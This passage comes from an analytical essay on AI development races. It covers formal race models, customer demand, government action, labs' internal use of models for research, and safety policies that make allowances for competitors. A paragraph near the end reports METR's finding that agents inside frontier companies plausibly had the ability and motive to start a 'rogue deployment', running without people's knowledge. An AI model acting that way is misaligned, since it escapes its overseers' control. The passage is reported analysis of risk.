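4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Take two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. Suppose that both have chosen a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which costs it 0.005. The cut pays, so the team makes it, and so does the other team. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the cost are equal, and half of such races end in disaster. In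 general, when neither team knows anything about capabilities,

risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or zero if μ is at least as large as *e* × *n*. The table uses this formula, and the paper's corresponding formulas for better-informed teams, with μ at 1.

| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
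| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. Enmity also matters a great deal. At a value of 1, a team would mind a rival's success as much as a disaster, which seems extreme for companies that compete over sales. Demand could raise enmity if the winner took the whole market, but no single company has done that so far.

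The model has no customers, and precautions can only lower a team's chance of finishing first. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that systems need some safety to be effective in the real world. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds customers. In its model, teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, but if the public finds out that a team has ignored safety, nobody adopts its product.

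Suppose ignoring safety makes a team 50% faster. Against a careful rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of the 50% it would get at equal speed. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions and the prize for finishing first, ignoring safety stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six. Demand then discourages carelessness, but only about faults that customers can discover. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a similar deterrent that doesn't depend on customers, a setback that becomes more likely the more often a team cuts corners.

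In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's previous choices. A laboratory game can't reproduce a company's lawyers, engineers or reputation, but the result fits Google's behaviour after ChatGPT overtook it.

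*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed recent model. In it, three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Income from customers along the way has no effect on their choices. They race for a commercial prize at the end, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. Each lab ignores most of the risk that its speed creates for the others. The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 6%.

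Those numbers are only illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half of their computing to research. But the model can help show what weaker demand would do. The speed of the race depends on the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, multiplied by how much arriving early helps a lab win it. When Gan halves the advantage of arriving early, which affects the racing labs in the same way as halving the prize's share, the race takes 29 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. A belief that customers will want very advanced AI could therefore drive a race even if present customers made no difference.

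Gan also tries to estimate how much of the extra danger comes from the contest and how much from labs ignoring the risk they pose to one another. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs first start to count the risk to others, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The share assigned to each cause depends on the order of removal because the two causes multiply each other, as demand and rivalry do in the example of the week's delay.

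In this model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three labs. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so each lab would still gain as much from speed.

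### Governments

A government can want more capable AI for its armed forces or scientists even if no consumer buys any. The American government explicitly aims to lead in AI, as in the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". In the same week, the president turned down proposals for cooperation with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

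Supporters of racing often describe the contest with China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing sacrifices safety for speed, that its supporters may overestimate the reward for winning, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to do so. If those points are right, racing is not even in a country's own interest. The argument is persuasive where the main danger is an accident that would hurt both countries, but less so to an official who thinks the other side will race anyway.

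National rivalry may speed up the development of AI models but limit their release. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A government that fears a foreign rival wants its own companies to build better models quickly, but it doesn't necessarily want everyone to have them. The order that took Fable and Mythos away from foreign users in June fits this pattern.

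The American government matters less as a buyer than its size suggests. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $200 million a day. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their products for $1 for a year, which suggests that they weren't seeking revenue from the deals. They may have wanted goodwill, or for federal workers to get into the habit of using their products.

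The government also pushes its own agencies to use AI. Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that the order known as the Genesis Mission directed the Energy Department and several science agencies to adopt AI, and that 24 technology companies sent representatives to the first official meeting on it. Such orders guarantee developers some users, regardless of what agency staff think of the product.

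Officials can delay a release as well as encourage one. In August 2026 they met the leading companies at the White House and agreed on a new voluntary framework for how the government deals with frontier models, building on June's process of review before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government didn't publish the rules and that smaller developers were unhappy. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

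A waiting period that applied to every leading developer could relieve some of the commercial pressure. Customers have less reason to leave a developer during a 30-day review if its rivals' next models must go through one too. This moves the developer towards the right-hand column of the first table. It works only if officials treat companies alike, and outsiders can't check that while the rules are private.

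### Research use inside the companies

Developers can also use a new model for their own research, which requires neither customers nor a release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much this had sped up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, employee surveys and about 15 interviews.

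METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. On these estimates, without that help, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

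The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other developers' models reduced the speed-up to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be where AI helps most. Still, METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and thinks a naive extrapolation suggests AI could be fully able to improve itself in less than a year.

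Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Under the 2013 racing model, keeping rivals ignorant can improve safety. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead and prevent everyone else from checking the most important part of the assessment.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model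 rated the degree of automation. None of the work reached the highest level, at which no human takes part.

A model may rate the work of similar models too generously, and a quarter of the tasks may account for much less than a quarter of the difficulty. The rise since February is more informative than the level, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. The rise also agrees in direction with METR's assessment, which relied on different evidence.

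Internal use of a model can be dangerous before the model goes on sale. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. Delaying a public launch does not reduce that risk, and may increase it if staff use the model heavily in the meantime.

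A developer can also cross a safety threshold without launching a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

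Some of a developer's value to investors may rest on this internal work. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI $52.8 billion a year. Those totals are four times the consumer subscribers and 11 times the business users it reported in February 2026. Yet OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion in September, more than 26 times that income. API sales would account for part of the difference. The hope of building an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI has named as a business goal, may account for another part.

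Internal use can give a developer a reason not to release a model. A model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner while rivals don't have it, and keeping it private leaves more chips for experiments. But a company without sales could keep buying chips to improve its models in private only as long as investors or a government funded it.

Rivalry also affects the pace of internal work. Anthropic says it would expect its measurements to change if developers coordinated to slow the frontier, as Amodei has called for. In saying this, the company admits that it does some of this work faster because others are doing the same.

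### Safety policies that mention competitors

Developers have made allowances for rivalry in the policies meant to restrain them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

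There is a reasonable argument for a clause that lets a developer loosen its safeguards after a careless competitor releases a dangerous capability. Once the public has the capability, a careful company that holds it back prevents little harm and loses customers. The argument is weaker if the second release would reach more people, or if the first company might still withdraw its model. And if several developers adopt the clause, one careless release can lead them all to loosen their safeguards, even if each stays slightly stricter than the careless company.

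In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. Time reported that under the new policy the company would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy would therefore not require a delay if Anthropic judged that it was behind, even if its model were very dangerous.

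On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they shared a distrust of Anthropic but did not necessarily agree on what it should do.

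Gan's model gives Kaplan's argument some support, since one lab's restraint achieves much less in the model than a common rule does. But it still achieves something, and a company that drops its own commitment also loses a way to show rivals and governments that restraint is possible. The change is strong evidence that rivalry influences what a developer will promise. It is unknown whether the change has yet altered a decision about a particular model.

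Neither OpenAI's clause nor Kaplan's explanation mentions customers, but customers may still matter. A company would be embarrassed to write that it will relax a safeguard if enough people want the product. Blaming a competitor is easier, even when the competitor matters mainly because it might take customers away.

### Which decisions each driver affects

If more capable models did not attract more demand, developers would lose most of their commercial reason to release a model this month instead of next, and they would not face the competition for customers that now makes delay expensive. National rivalry and internal research would still push them to build better models, at least while someone was willing to pay. These pressures also affect different decisions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

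| Driver | Decision it affects most | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers already using a model | Whether to withdraw it | Fair: GPT-4o's return is a clear case, but there are few others |
| Rivalry for customers | When to release | Good on how fast customers leave, weaker on how far this moves release dates |
| Financing | How much computing to commit to, and so how soon better models must follow | Good on the sums involved, weak on any single release |
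| Governments | Who gets a model first, and whether it stays on sale | Good on what officials did, poor on why |
| Internal research use | How fast to build the next model, and how widely to use it before release | Fair: two kinds of evidence agree, but Anthropic supplied both and redacted much of one |
| Policy clauses about competitors | Whether to keep a safeguard, or pause, when others don't | Good on the wording, weak on the effect |
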